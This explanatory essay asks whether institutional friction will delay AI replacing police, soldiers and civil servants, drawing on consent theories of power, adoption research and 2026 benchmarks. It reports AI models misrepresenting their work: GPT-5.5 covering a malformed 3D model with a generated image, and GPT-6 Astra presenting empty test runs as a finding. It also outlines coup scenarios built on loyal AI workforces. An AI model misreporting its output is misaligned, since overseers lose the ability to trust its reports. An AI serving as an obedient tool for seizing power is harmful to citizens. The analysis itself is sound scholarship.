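# Arguments that institutional friction will delay the replacement of state workers by AI

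## Why rulers need staff, and what a delay would protect

Governments act through people. A tax raises money only if clerks assess and collect it, and a curfew holds only if police officers enforce it. These people can refuse, work slowly or ignore violations, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. In 2025 several writers on artificial intelligence argued that AI could end this dependence by doing the work instead. One reply accepts that AI may become good enough, but holds that procurement rules, legal duties, security approvals, unions and habit would keep people in these jobs for years after a machine could do them. Such obstacles are called *institutional friction*, which covers anything in rules, organisations or people that delays the use of a technology after it works.

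According to this argument, rulers will need soldiers and clerks for longer than the technology alone would suggest, though not necessarily forever. The value of this delay depends on what soldiers and clerks can do with their position in the meantime. An older body of theory explains why they have any power at all.

### Power as cooperation

The French judge Étienne de La Boétie made an early version of this argument in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1552. He described tyranny as a chain of men held together by profit. Five or six men have access to the tyrant. Six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred appoint six thousand more to run provinces and finances and carry out orders. He thought armed guards did little to protect a tyrant, and claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

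About two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". The argument about AI mostly concerns the guards, because a ruler can coerce a population that hates him as long as somebody is willing to do the coercing.

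The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory on this observation. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) held that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources: authority, the number of people who obey and assist, those people's skills and knowledge, habits and attitudes of obedience, material resources, and sanctions, by which he meant punishments. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishing people who do not cooperate requires someone to inflict the punishment, and a ruler who relies on loyal police to punish everyone else still has to keep the police loyal. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls this the consent theory of power. "Consent" is used broadly here to cover passive acquiescence as well as active support, so a conscript who obeys out of fear also consents.

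Activists have turned the theory into a practical checklist. Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues (2007) wrote *Pillars of Support* as part of a training course for nonviolent movements. The title is Sharp's term for the institutions that supply a regime with its power, including the police, the military, the courts and the civil service. They point out that rulers cannot collect taxes, prepare a budget, direct traffic, train an army or even milk a cow by themselves. Officials can withdraw their support without a mutiny, by ignoring an order or carrying it out slowly, badly or only in part. If a licence to build a house requires ten permits from different departments, any one of those departments can block construction.

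Sharp also proposed that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent of the institutions that stop cooperating, and the degree to which the rulers depend on them. This is a rule of thumb, since he offered no way to measure any of the three. A resistance movement tries to increase the number of people who refuse, whereas AI would reduce the ruler's dependence on them. State workers have *leverage*, or power over a ruler, because he needs their work and they can withhold it. If a ruler no longer depended on his police force at all, its officers would have no leverage, and he would lose nothing even if they all resigned on the same morning.

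### The claim that AI could end the dependence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this possibility at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. Like Sharp, they start from the point that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace those people with systems loyal to a single person. They argue that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that a head of state with an obedient AI workforce would no longer face it.

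In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and must put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead and replaces human staff with the loyal systems. Resignation is one of the plainest forms of withdrawal in Sharp's theory, but here it does the president little harm because he was already getting rid of the officials.

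*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways power could concentrate, and describes a dictator who suppresses uprisings with drones and robots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a related worry that doesn't depend on a dictator. It argues that states serve human needs partly because they depend on human participation. This is true to some degree even of totalitarian states, which need people to staff their security apparatus. Officials also apply the law with discretion, which keeps institutions tied to ordinary human judgement. If AI took over many of these functions, the tie could weaken or reverse without anyone planning it.

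Leverage of this kind has worked in the past, though unevenly. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic regime. The officers had the guns, but they needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function. Davidson worries that powerful AI could replace the parts of society that refuse to cooperate. Leverage often fails even without AI, he said, because soldiers want to end up on the winning side. An army that dislikes a new ruler may therefore obey him because each soldier believes the others support him. Sharp recognised a version of this problem, and stressed that people must refuse together, in large numbers, and usually through organisations.

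The Forethought report says that replacing state workers with AI becomes dangerous under two conditions. First, AI has to become far more capable than it was in 2025, better than top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and public administration, and able to control robots that do physical work. Second, governments and militaries have to deploy it. Arguments from friction dispute the second condition, and the report partly agrees with them, since it says that full automation will not happen overnight.

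There is also disagreement about what AI replacements would obey. Forethought expects developers and governments to face pressure to make state AI follow the law, and does not think such systems would be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. An AI that refused illegal orders would provide some check on leaders, but it would not give state workers leverage. Its designers would have built in the check, and they, or whoever controls them later, might remove it.

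### What AI can do and what states rely on

By December 2026 the case for delay can no longer rest on AI being weak. In November the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and a sister version, Mythos 5.2, built on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects. No other model in the table reached 22% on that index. On a simulated robotics test it scored 64.9%, while the other models scored between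 27.6% and 39.4%. Office work is therefore closer to automation than patrol work, but AI is advancing in both.

*Substitution* means that AI does a state function so that the ruler no longer needs the people who did it. *Assistance* means that those people stay and use AI to work faster. If the work would stop when the staff walked out, the state still relies on people, however much software they use.

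The US military offers the best-documented contrast. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that its AI systems in August 2026 were mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He cites an official's figures for Maven, a targeting system: staff once handled fewer than a hundred targets a day, image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Yet in the first thirty-eight days of the war with Iran, US forces struck a little over 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, so something other than target processing presumably set the pace. Similarly, most of the small first-person-view drones in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, are only as effective as the pilot.

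It is not always clear whether AI is assisting workers or replacing them. Waymo's self-driving taxis carry no driver, but Steckler notes that the company employs remote operators in the United States and the Philippines who tell the cars how to get through difficult situations. The drivers have lost whatever leverage they had, but Waymo still needs the remote operators, who could in principle strike.

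*Adoption lag* is the time between AI being able to do a job and an institution relying on it for that job. Not every obstacle between a laboratory and a battlefield belongs in it. Steckler sorts the barriers into eight groups, and the first is technical: the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers, for instance, perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. While that is so, AI cannot yet do the job, and the lag has not begun. His groups for culture, bureaucracy, politics, testing, integration and oversight are friction proper. (Industrial capacity sits awkwardly between the two, since a missing factory is neither a rule nor a flaw in the software.)

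Steckler uses the US Army's fitness test as an example of friction in a change that involved almost no technology and required no inventions. In 2013 the Army began work on replacing its test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It piloted a new test in 2017 and made it official in 2022, but ran into trouble with the test and with Congress, and settled on a different one in June 2025, twelve years after the work began.

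### The argument for delay

With these terms in place, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. AI becomes able to do the jobs a state must get done, such as policing, tax collection and adjudication, without the people who do them now.
2. Each institutional friction adds an adoption lag before the state relies on AI for those jobs.
3. During the lag, the ruler still needs people to do them.
4. People whose work a ruler needs, and who can withhold it, have leverage over him.
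5. So state workers keep their leverage for as long as the lag lasts.

The first premise includes most of the other side's claims about the technology, and the fourth is Sharp's theory applied to state employees. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second and third.

The second premise needs care because lags do not always add up. Suppose a security approval takes one year and a negotiation with a union takes two. If the negotiation starts only after the approval, the total delay is three years. If both run at once, the delay is two years, and abolishing the security approval would save no time. A long list of frictions may therefore cause a shorter delay than the sum of the individual lags, because the total delay is set by the slowest series of steps that must happen in order.

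If the argument holds, the delay preserves state workers' ability to refuse orders. Police officers who are still employed ten years after robots could have replaced them can still refuse to fire on a crowd, and so remain a check on the ruler. The delay would also allow time to write rules for the systems that come afterwards. Forethought recommends, among other things, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It wants such measures in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. But friction would not delay every danger. In the same report, Forethought warns that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to develop autonomous weapons and secretly build their own force, even if the state's military had not deployed such systems first.

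The argument fails if the lags turn out to be short or if someone removes them. Much friction consists of rules, which rulers can change, and a head of state who wants to be free of his civil service has a motive to waive the procedures that protect it. Forethought expects wars, pandemics and political instability to create opportunities for rapid deployment with little oversight. Steckler thinks a total war with a peer adversary would reduce most of the barriers he studied, but that some technical and industrial problems would remain however urgent the need, and that fitting new systems together at scale would still be hard. Those remaining barriers apply to an army that has to fight another army, and a ruler who only wants to hold down an unarmed population may need much less.

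Alternatively, state workers may lose their leverage before AI has fully replaced them. The third premise is that the ruler still needs people, but it leaves open how many and which ones. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and Davidson told Filan that secret control of a tenth of a force of AI systems might be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI that assists workers could have a similar effect, since a ruler whose remaining analysts each do the work of fifty can do without most of them and choose the rest for loyalty. In that case, slow adoption might keep thousands of people employed for another decade but do little to limit the ruler's power.

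## The general case that institutions adopt technology slowly

The best-known general argument that AI will spread slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call these technologies "normal", even though both transformed society, because people adopted them gradually and stayed in control of them. They expect the same of AI, with its large economic and social effects arriving over decades.

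They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, although they consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent. Their argument therefore still applies if AI becomes able to do most of the work of a government office.

### Four stages, each with its own speed

The essay separates *invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, from *innovation*, the development of products that use those methods. People and organisations then have to adopt the products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide adoption into two stages. Individuals first learn to use a product. Organisations and laws later change to take advantage of it, which often requires many parties to act together.

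For an office that pays disability benefits, the invention is a language model that can interpret a claim, and the innovation is a program that connects the model to the office's files. Early adoption begins when a caseworker tries the program on the claims she handles. She loses her leverage only in the final stage, when the office rewrites its procedures, and perhaps the legislature amends the law, so that the office processes claims without a caseworker.

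Progress at one stage does little to speed up the next. In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He and Kapoor say in the guide that, for the same reason, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis.

The main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Many factories first used one large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also required new buildings and new ways of training and managing workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David's finding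 that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. An agency that gives its caseworkers a chatbot and changes nothing else is at roughly the same stage as a factory that replaced its steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts.

Slow adoption can also hold back the technology. Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing, which is possible only where people already use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. A system meant to replace police officers would presumably need years on patrol, so a police force would have to let it patrol before it was fully competent.

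Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest in fields where errors can kill people, and write that use in these fields lags decades behind innovation. One of their examples is a program from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Policing and adjudication carry comparable stakes, so by their reasoning these should be among the last jobs a state hands over to AI.

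Other estimates are in years rather than decades. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. This estimate is probably shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor's because it covers the adoption of individual products, while theirs covers the reorganisation of whole fields. The case for delay depends heavily on which kind of change the replacement of state workers would resemble, because a four-year lag could end within a president's first term, while a thirty-year lag would outlast most rulers.

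Radiology is the best evidence that jobs can survive after AI seems able to do them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show radiology jobs projected to grow for decades, and he says this doesn't seem to be because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, civil servants might also keep their jobs after AI is technically able to replace them. But radiology is only one profession, and patients didn't have the motive to get rid of radiologists that a ruler may have to get rid of civil servants.

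State institutions can be even slower. The guide mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernising have become obvious. Replacement technology exists and few people defend the old system on its merits, so the delay comes almost entirely from the institutions.

By late 2026 AI had advanced a long way, and the thesis had shifted slightly in emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. But they call such delays the starting point of the analysis, and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster.

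Kapoor and colleagues, who have argued most carefully that bottlenecks exist, also want to remove some of them. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and they have founded a non-profit, STABL, partly to work out how institutions should reform. If they succeed in government, the lag will be shorter and friction will protect state workers for less time.

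### How widely governments use AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reported in September 2025 that governments trail the private sector in using AI and often get no further than pilots. In the United States, civilian agencies must list their uses of AI in a yearly inventory. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in the latest inventory, which covers 2025 and came out in April 2026. That was 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60 percent were pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

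The growth rate is less certain than it looks. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put it at 105 percent because it started from a lower total for 2024. Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. A NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much. Without NASA in either year, growth falls from 69 percent to about 50 percent. About 9 percent of the uses on the list had already ended.

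Use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and code, grew faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in July 2025 that the number of uses at selected agencies had risen ninefold in a year. That figure, too, counts one team's experiment the same as a tool that thousands of people rely on.

The civilian record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well. Agencies start many projects, but most of those whose stage is known are not yet part of regular operations. Brookings blames a shortage of technical staff, a culture that avoids risk, public distrust, and rules for buying and funding technology. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. But several technologists who had expanded a pilot successfully told Brookings that a superior's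 support was decisive, and White House directives often gave them cover. At least some of this friction can therefore be overcome when leaders want to overcome it.

The military moved much faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial AI models, but sources report very different numbers of users. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal as "used by 3 million" personnel, about the size of the department's entire workforce. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users.

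In September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, gave more useful numbers, reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper 2026). Of 3 million personnel, 1.7 million had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Mazol also explained that the figure of 80,000 referred to people who used generative AI, including the department's homemade models, when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. The growth from there therefore took well over a year, not six months. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than his total. Both figures can be correct only if officials counted users in different ways.

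Even Mazol's figure of half a million people after nine months shows that access to software can spread quickly through a large state institution once its leaders decide to provide it. But the portal mainly helps existing staff with back-office work. Software agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, come closer to replacing workers. Harper notes that Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, again to help with their own jobs. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, reported nearly 200 autonomous agents in September 2026. The gap between those two numbers suggests that people use the word "agent" loosely.

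These figures don't measure job losses. An agency can list fifty uses of AI and employ as many people as before, and staff cuts don't show that AI has taken over the work. The Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025, but most of the AI uses whose stage was known in that year's inventory were still pilots or plans, so AI can't have been doing the work of most of the people who left. Some governments intend to employ fewer people, as a Dutch plan to cut civil servants shows, but evidence that AI has replaced workers would have to come from an office that lost its staff and kept up its work because AI was doing it.

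The counts also give every use equal weight, although some matter much more for leverage than others. FedScoop describes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. These are only two of the 3,600 uses counted, but they make it harder for officials to resist an order they dislike, which they can often do by leaving old wording in place and hoping that nobody looks. Political leaders could therefore gain control over staff without replacing anyone.

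### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

Electricity needed wires, motors and new factories, whereas most office AI runs on computers people already own. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 percent of students at an elite college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The students needed no new devices and could use it for free. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) noted that 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five.

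Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that deployment and diffusion are different. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan compares the 40 percent of US adults who used generative AI with an estimate that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

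Those numbers come from 2025 or earlier, and one of their examples suggests that adoption can be fast. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began to switch to such a model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use rose dramatically. Habit had looked like a barrier, but OpenAI removed much of it with one product change. An agency that has already given its staff a chatbot could get a much more capable one in the same way, without anyone there deciding to adopt it.

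But wiring was only part of what delayed the factories, and a tax office would still have to reorganise even though AI runs on existing computers. The comparison also works better for clerks than for police officers and soldiers. Replacing someone who patrols a street requires a machine that can do the same, and manufacturers would have to build those machines in large numbers.

A more serious challenge is that AI might do some of the reorganising. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this view to the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. Advanced systems might adapt to the organisation they work in, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system might convert an agency's old records and write the new manuals. AI might also make much of the redesign unnecessary.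 If it can use the same software and answer the same emails as a clerk, the agency can replace the clerk and leave the rest of the office as it was.

The guide's answer is that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them. This is more convincing for some delays than for others. More capable AI can do more of the work of converting records, but a new statute will still need a vote. The remaining delays would then mostly be those that require someone's permission. A hospital must wait for its regulator, but a head of state may be able to give the permission himself or appoint someone who will.

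### Whether the thesis could turn out to be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor say many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. They say its core is the causal chain from capability through products and adoption to social effects, not any particular prediction about those effects. This invites the objection that nothing could refute the thesis, since such a chain is compatible with both slow and fast adoption.

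The objection works against the causal chain but not against the original essay's forecast that the large effects are decades away, which events could prove wrong. The argument for delay needs that forecast because its second premise is about how long the lag will last, and the framework fits a lag of two years as well as one of thirty. People who find the framework obviously true may therefore have accepted much less than the sceptical case requires.

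Evidence so far doesn't settle the forecast either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, while its effects on the whole economy have been hard to find. Slow integration would produce that pattern, but so would the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which organisations spend years reorganising with little gain and then improve quickly. One critic, the blogger oliviahelens, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but thinks the essay being criticised understates how much AI will change and how urgently governments need to prepare.

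Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself by automating AI research. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Such tests may warn of a coming jump in capabilities, but they can't show how a ministry would respond.

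Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe economies, whereas sceptics apply their thesis to governments. In an economy, thousands of firms decide separately whether to adopt a technology, and they keep it only if it improves their work. A government has one leadership, and its orders reach everyone on the payroll. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force, for example, all made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform within months of its launch. A ruler may also judge the results differently from a firm. If he mainly wants officials who can't refuse him, he might accept worse tax assessments and slower permits, and replace his staff well before AI had raised anyone's productivity.

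## Errors, rare cases and the extra work AI creates

A ruler who will accept worse tax assessments still needs some assessments. AI that gets almost every step right may fail to produce them, because most government work takes many steps and a single mistake can spoil the result.

Suppose a benefit claim takes 50 steps, such as reading a form, checking a wage record and applying a rule, and an AI system performs each one correctly 99 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, about 61 percent of claims will be free of errors (0.99^50). At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, about 95 percent will be. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore cuts the share of claims with errors from about 39 percent to about 5 percent.

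Small failure rates also add up across a country. An agency that gets 1 percent of its 10 million yearly decisions wrong makes 100,000 errors a year. If a caseworker needs a day to correct each one, this work would occupy about 450 full-time staff. But if staff used to spend an hour on each of the 10 million decisions, the agency once needed about 5,700 of them, so correcting errors would protect some jobs, though fewer than one in ten.

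### Rare cases and missing facts

Average accuracy doesn't show which kinds of cases AI gets wrong. Suppose 1 percent of those 10 million cases are unusual, and AI is right on 99.5 percent of the ordinary cases but only half of the unusual ones. It would get 50,000 unusual cases wrong and still be 99 percent accurate overall. If those mistakes lead to people losing their homes or going to prison, they may do more harm than all the other mistakes together.

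In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI products on 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment insurance, using the state's own guidance for its officials. When a question contained all the necessary facts, the products were right 84 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers had left necessary facts out of more than half of the questions, so the correct response to those was to ask for more information. Average accuracy on these incomplete questions was 15 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68 percent of them, although none contained a reason to disqualify the claimant. An agency that tested these products only on complete files would not have found this problem.

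Telling the models to hold back improved their results on incomplete cases but made them worse on complete ones. GPT 5.2 rose from 30 to 90 percent on the first kind and fell from 85 to 68 percent on the second. The researchers did better when they divided the work, so that one copy of a model listed the facts the law requires, another compared the file with the list, and a third reviewed the result. With this arrangement, Sonnet 4.5 scored 89 percent on both kinds of case, compared with 42 percent overall without it. Real files are messier than these constructed ones, with conflicting accounts as well as gaps, but an agency could apparently fix much of this problem without waiting for a better model.

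*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Michigan began using a model in 2013 to find fraudulent unemployment claims and falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. An agency that runs the same flawed program everywhere repeats the same mistake everywhere, an example of *correlated failure*, whereas a caseworker with a mistaken idea of fraud harms only the people on her own list.

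*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. It separates several questions that an accuracy score does not distinguish: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. For a ruler, the most important change in conditions may be a political crisis. Police officers spend most days on thefts and traffic accidents, so a system could do well on a year of ordinary police work and still fail during mass protests in the capital.

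Arrests and crowd control pose different problems from paperwork. A benefit claim reaches an AI system as text, and an official can often reverse a bad decision by sending another letter. To arrest someone who resists, a machine has to move through a building it has never seen, hold a struggling person without injuring him, and detect if he stops breathing. Scores on office tasks don't measure these abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the AI writer Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, but his definition excluded physical work and dealing with other people. The Dutch plan to cut about 15 percent of civil servants exempts police and defence, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). But the engineering problem is easier for a ruler who doesn't mind injuries, because dispersing a crowd by force takes less skill than making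 a lawful arrest.

### What the 2026 tests found

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects instead of single steps. The projects are real and come from fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November.

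Even the best model therefore falls short on most projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success did not decline as projects took human professionals longer, contrary to what the 50-step arithmetic would suggest. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, yet failed at jobs that take people less time, such as transcribing music. The arithmetic shows how small errors can accumulate, but it doesn't predict which jobs AI will fail at.

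The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed far too many projects from the newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce the attractive picture that was supposed to show it. To catch this, a judge has to open the design software and inspect the 3D model, which current AI does badly. Benefit files are mostly text, so AI may be better at checking those.

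Tests on office work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at their research institute, Epoch AI, do regularly. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements for employees on average. The institute counts this as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the test runs returned no answer, and presented the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing. Yet Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped them from the test and now partly automates them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard.

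Errors are easier to manage if a system declines to answer questions it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. In autumn 2026 the firm calculated how often models guessed when they could not answer a question correctly. The rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Overall error rates are lower, because these percentages exclude the questions a model answered correctly. A model that answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly would give about 12 wrong answers at a guessing rate of 59 percent, and about one at 4 percent.

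The cautious model would be better for both claimants and staff. In this example, it leaves about 19 of every 100 questions unanswered, so an office that relied on it would have to keep staff to handle the hardest fifth of its cases.

Agencies have few AI tests designed for their own work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all its criteria, which include realistic tasks and attention to the process as well as the answer. The trial by Magesh and colleagues is an exception because it used real unemployment claims from Colorado. Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide such claims, alternated weeks with and without an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing which involved AI. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft,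 which could easily be chance, and did not detectably improve quality. But when reviewers compared the model's unedited questions with those that officials had originally sent, they preferred the model's 54 percent of the time and the officials' 31 percent.

In this trial, the model seemed to do about as well as an experienced adjudicator, and combining the two added almost nothing. That is some evidence against the idea that AI will assist staff for a long time before it replaces them, but the evidence is thin. The comparison with the original questions rests on 90 pairs, and adjudicators in the trial wrote better questions than the originals even without AI, perhaps because they had no backlog to clear. The model also only wrote questions and did not decide claims. On the other hand, it was a small model that could run inside the state's own computer system, and much stronger ones existed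 by the time the results came out.

Assistance worked better in Los Angeles, where caseworkers used a chatbot to navigate the rules of benefit programmes but still handled clients themselves. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which covers a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in the city, found that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases.

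### Claims and complaints written with AI

While agencies try out AI on their existing work, the public is using AI to send them more requests. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the term *agentic flooding* for cases where AI causes a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. They searched 12 countries, started with 2,288 services that might be affected, and kept 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials blamed AI for the change in 58 of these cases, and a reputable outside source did in the rest.

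In 87 percent of cases, the extra work came from people who used a chatbot to write legally sophisticated text and generally sent it in by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reported that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 54 percent more complaints in 2025, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help. Many such claims have little merit but still take time to read. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years* reports that a tribunal awarded $80 to a tenant in New Zealand who had used AI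 to claim $40,000 over problems that included a broken dryer.

How much of the increase is due to AI remains uncertain. Schmitz and colleagues have yearly figures for only 25 of their cases, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT came out. They describe the strain as moderate so far.

In principle, the extra work could protect jobs. In a French government trial, an AI assistant cut the time staff spent on writing by about 12 percent. If a German court saved as much time on all its work, it would still need about 36 percent more hours to handle a 55 percent rise in cases. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, raised this difficulty with the Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs. In remarks published by The Straits Times, she said that AI can reduce the number of officials but also create new needs when people use it to bombard agencies with complaints, and that hiring had increased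 after earlier cuts.

So far, though, governments have more often turned to software. They introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 cases, they made requests harder to submit, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Hiring is difficult on a tight budget, and political leaders can cite a backlog as a respectable reason to automate. Most of the tools handle only one step, so officials still do the rest.

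Flooding the state with complaints also creates work only if its rulers feel obliged to answer. A ruler who feels no such obligation can stop accepting complaints, and the officials who used to read them would have no leverage over him.

### Which errors a ruler would tolerate

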